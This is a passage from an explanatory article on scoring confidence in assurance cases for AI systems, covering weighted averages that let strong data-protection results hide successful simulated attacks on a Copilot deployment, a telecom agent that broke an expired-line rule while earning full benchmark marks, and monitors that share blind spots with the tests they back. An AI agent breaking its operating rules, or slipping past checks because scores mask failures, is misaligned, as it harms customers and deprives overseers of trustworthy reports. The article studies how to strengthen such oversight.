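The data branch scores 0.85 and passes its minimum of 0.80. The user branch scores 0.77 and fails, mainly because simulated attacks succeeded in three of ten attempts. The top-level score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or 81.8%. This exceeds the board's 80% threshold, so the claim gets the status "Green with Exceptions", and the failed branch triggers repair work.

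The board claimed both data protection and resistance to attack, so a failure of either should defeat the claim. But in an average, a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on the other. If the four data tests had scored perfectly, the top score would still have been 80.8% even with attacks succeeding in eight of ten attempts. Lupo and colleagues recognise this danger, but reply that software checks each part separately and keeps every failure on record as an exception. That protects a manager who reads the exceptions more than one who oversees hundreds of systems and looks at the colours.

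Lupo and colleagues also describe the method ambiguously. They write in one place that a part's pass or fail becomes the input to the part above it, but their calculation passes up the scores. With pass or fail as the input, the same seven tests would give the claim 60%, well short of the threshold.

### What pass or fail leaves out

Reducing results to pass or fail lets one program handle every tool, but it loses information needed to judge the combined claim. For example, a branch that scores 0.81 passes just as one that scores 0.99 does, and an attack that reveals the canteen menu counts the same as one that reveals the payroll.

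A success rate also doesn't show the number of attempts. If three attacks in ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. If three hundred in a thousand succeed, it narrows to about 27% to 33%. Both results appear in the tree as 0.70. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) keeps more of this information by carrying belief, disbelief and uncertainty up the argument as separate numbers. Zhao suggests adding confidence intervals to Formal Safety Assertions, and signed expert reviews for properties with no simple metric, but has not yet built either.

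Finally, separate pass rates do not show which calls failed. The number of calls that break at least one rule depends on whether the same calls break several, so the rates alone are not enough to calculate it.

### Checking the reasoning before the numbers

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI have spent several years on a more cautious approach, which they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It separates questions that a single score mixes together. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess logical soundness, probability, the outcome of deliberate challenges, and the remaining risks.

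Reviewers first look for defeaters and resolve each one, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They then check that every claim follows from the claims below it, together with a side-claim that states the conditions for the step. They estimate their confidence in the argument only if it is sound. In the Copilot example, reviewers would stop at the failed user branch before calculating the 81.8%.

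Evidence also has to discriminate between a true claim and a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use is

$$\log \frac{\Pr(E \mid C)}{\Pr(E \mid \neg C)}$$

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. A positive value means that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true. Huang's figures allow a rough calculation for the benchmark score in the telecom case. Full marks went to 22 of the 30 runs that broke the expired-line rule (73%), and to 203 of the other 426 (48%). The value is therefore negative. The runs involved different tasks, so this does not make full marks a sign of a violation, but it does confirm that they were no support for G3.

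The side-claim has to cover interactions between parts. Complex systems often fail because of unexpected interactions between components that each work correctly, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). The telecom system could fail this way because the billing record can be up to an hour late. The agent could restore a line that had just expired even if the billing system, the agent and the gate each scored 1.0 for meeting its own specification, and no rule for combining those scores would reveal the problem.

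### Choosing a rule for confidence

For arguments that pass the logical check, Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two calculations. One multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other adds up the doubts, which is the union bound again. Both give very low figures for large arguments. In an example from *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), each claim rests on three others and a side-claim, and confidence in every item at the bottom is 99%. Multiplying gives a confidence of about a half after three levels and below a tenth after four.

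By December 2025, they no longer recommended either calculation for general use. The newer method chooses a rule according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. With confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three claims, the choice makes an enormous difference:

| How the three claims support the one above | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about their overlap | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
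| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply | 0.61 |
| All must hold, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, with later figures revised to 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The three figures alone therefore do not determine the answer. The file also has to store the reason for splitting the claim, which in GSN would belong in the strategy.

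*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires detecting a new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), revising the safety case within five days (81%) and taking the system offline within another day (56%). Each percentage applies only if the previous step worked, so the correct method is to multiply them, which gives about 22% confidence in the whole claim. Adding the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) would give zero confidence, because they total more than 100%.

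*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether such a figure is worth the effort of producing. One use is to find the weakest part of an argument, which here is detection. According to Rushby, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini also used Assurance 2.0. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence found the results of little direct use.

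### Why two tests can count as little more than one

The 0.997 in the last row of the table depends on the doubts being independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two claims that each deserve 49% confidence. Together they give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they cover the same doubts, and 98% if they cover separate doubts.

Tests often overlap because they use the same data or labels. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of violations. If they err independently, only 1% of violations get past both. Now suppose that 8% of violations are mislabeled in a dataset used to develop both checkers, so both miss all of those. Each still misses 10%, but slightly more than 8% now get past both. The pair catches about as many violations as 1.1 independent checkers would. Huang's monitor and the benchmark overlapped in this way.

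Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with ordinary software. Engineers often derive both the program and the expected test results from one specification. If the specification is wrong, both may contain the same mistake, so the tests may not reveal it. In their model, which uses invented probabilities, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring a specification that engineers can test well cuts this to 13% without adding any tests.

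Overlap can also come from shared infrastructure. For example, a claim that programs are kept apart in time and a claim that they are kept apart in memory may both depend on the same operating system. Software can search provenance records for inputs that two results share. An engineer would then have to estimate how much the overlap matters.

### Counterexamples to confidence scores

The main challenge to putting numbers on confidence in an assurance case comes from NASA. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods and changed the inventors' own examples to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine of the methods, they found a case where the result was implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby, in later papers, report that they found one for all twelve, but Graydon and Holloway had no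 suitable example to change for the other three.

In one kind of counterexample, many good results hide a missing or bad one. For example, the agent complied with the expired-line rule in only 2 of the 32 runs where the rule applied. If it had followed the other nineteen rules perfectly, its average compliance across all twenty would still have been 95%.

An average across claims depends on how the author divides them. With two claims at 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

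In a third example, the claim is that engineers have eliminated all the hazards on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer each of these. A claim that is almost certainly false would fail the logical check, so the average would never be calculated. If an author splits one test campaign into ten, each part has less evidence, so confidence in each should fall. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so doubt about the list of hazards would reduce the final figure in proportion.

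The reply about the list is convincing. The reply about splitting is only partly convincing, because it relies on the author to lower the ten figures. Fixed weights are safer. If the stronger claim covers half the risk, its ten parts should share that half, and the result stays at 72.5% however the author divides the claim. The reply about hidden failures works when a claim is clearly false, but somebody still has to decide whether a claim at 70% counts as true. It also doesn't protect methods such as TAIP, which calculate a total even when a branch has failed.

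Answering counterexamples does not show that a method works. Graydon and Holloway found hardly any evidence that any of the twelve methods gives trustworthy results. The most substantial evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students, which seems to have used the same answers to tune the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but nobody checked whether it did. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method and the two 2026 proposals come with neither.

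### Comparing predictions with failures

The dispute is over whether a combined score predicts how a system will behave, which a company could test. Before each release, it could record the score and a specific prediction based on it, such as a 90% chance that fewer than one call in a hundred will break any rule in the first month. After that month, it would count the violations. Supporters of a score like TAIP's 81.8% would first have to say what should happen more often at 82% than at 92%, because the score does not yet predict anything.

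The checks that count failures must not share data or labels with the tests behind the score, because failures that both miss would make the predictions look more accurate than they are. A company that blocks releases with low scores also never learns whether they would have failed. It could run some of these releases with simulated customers, or with staff who approve each action.

It takes about 140 independent predictions to confirm that predictions of 90% come true 90% of the time, to within five percentage points. A company with weekly releases would need almost three years, or longer if successive versions are much alike, but a supplier with many customers could pool their results. Companies should also compare the combined score with simpler predictors, such as the worst single test result or the previous version's failure rate. If the combined score is no more accurate than these,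 it would be better to show managers the separate results.
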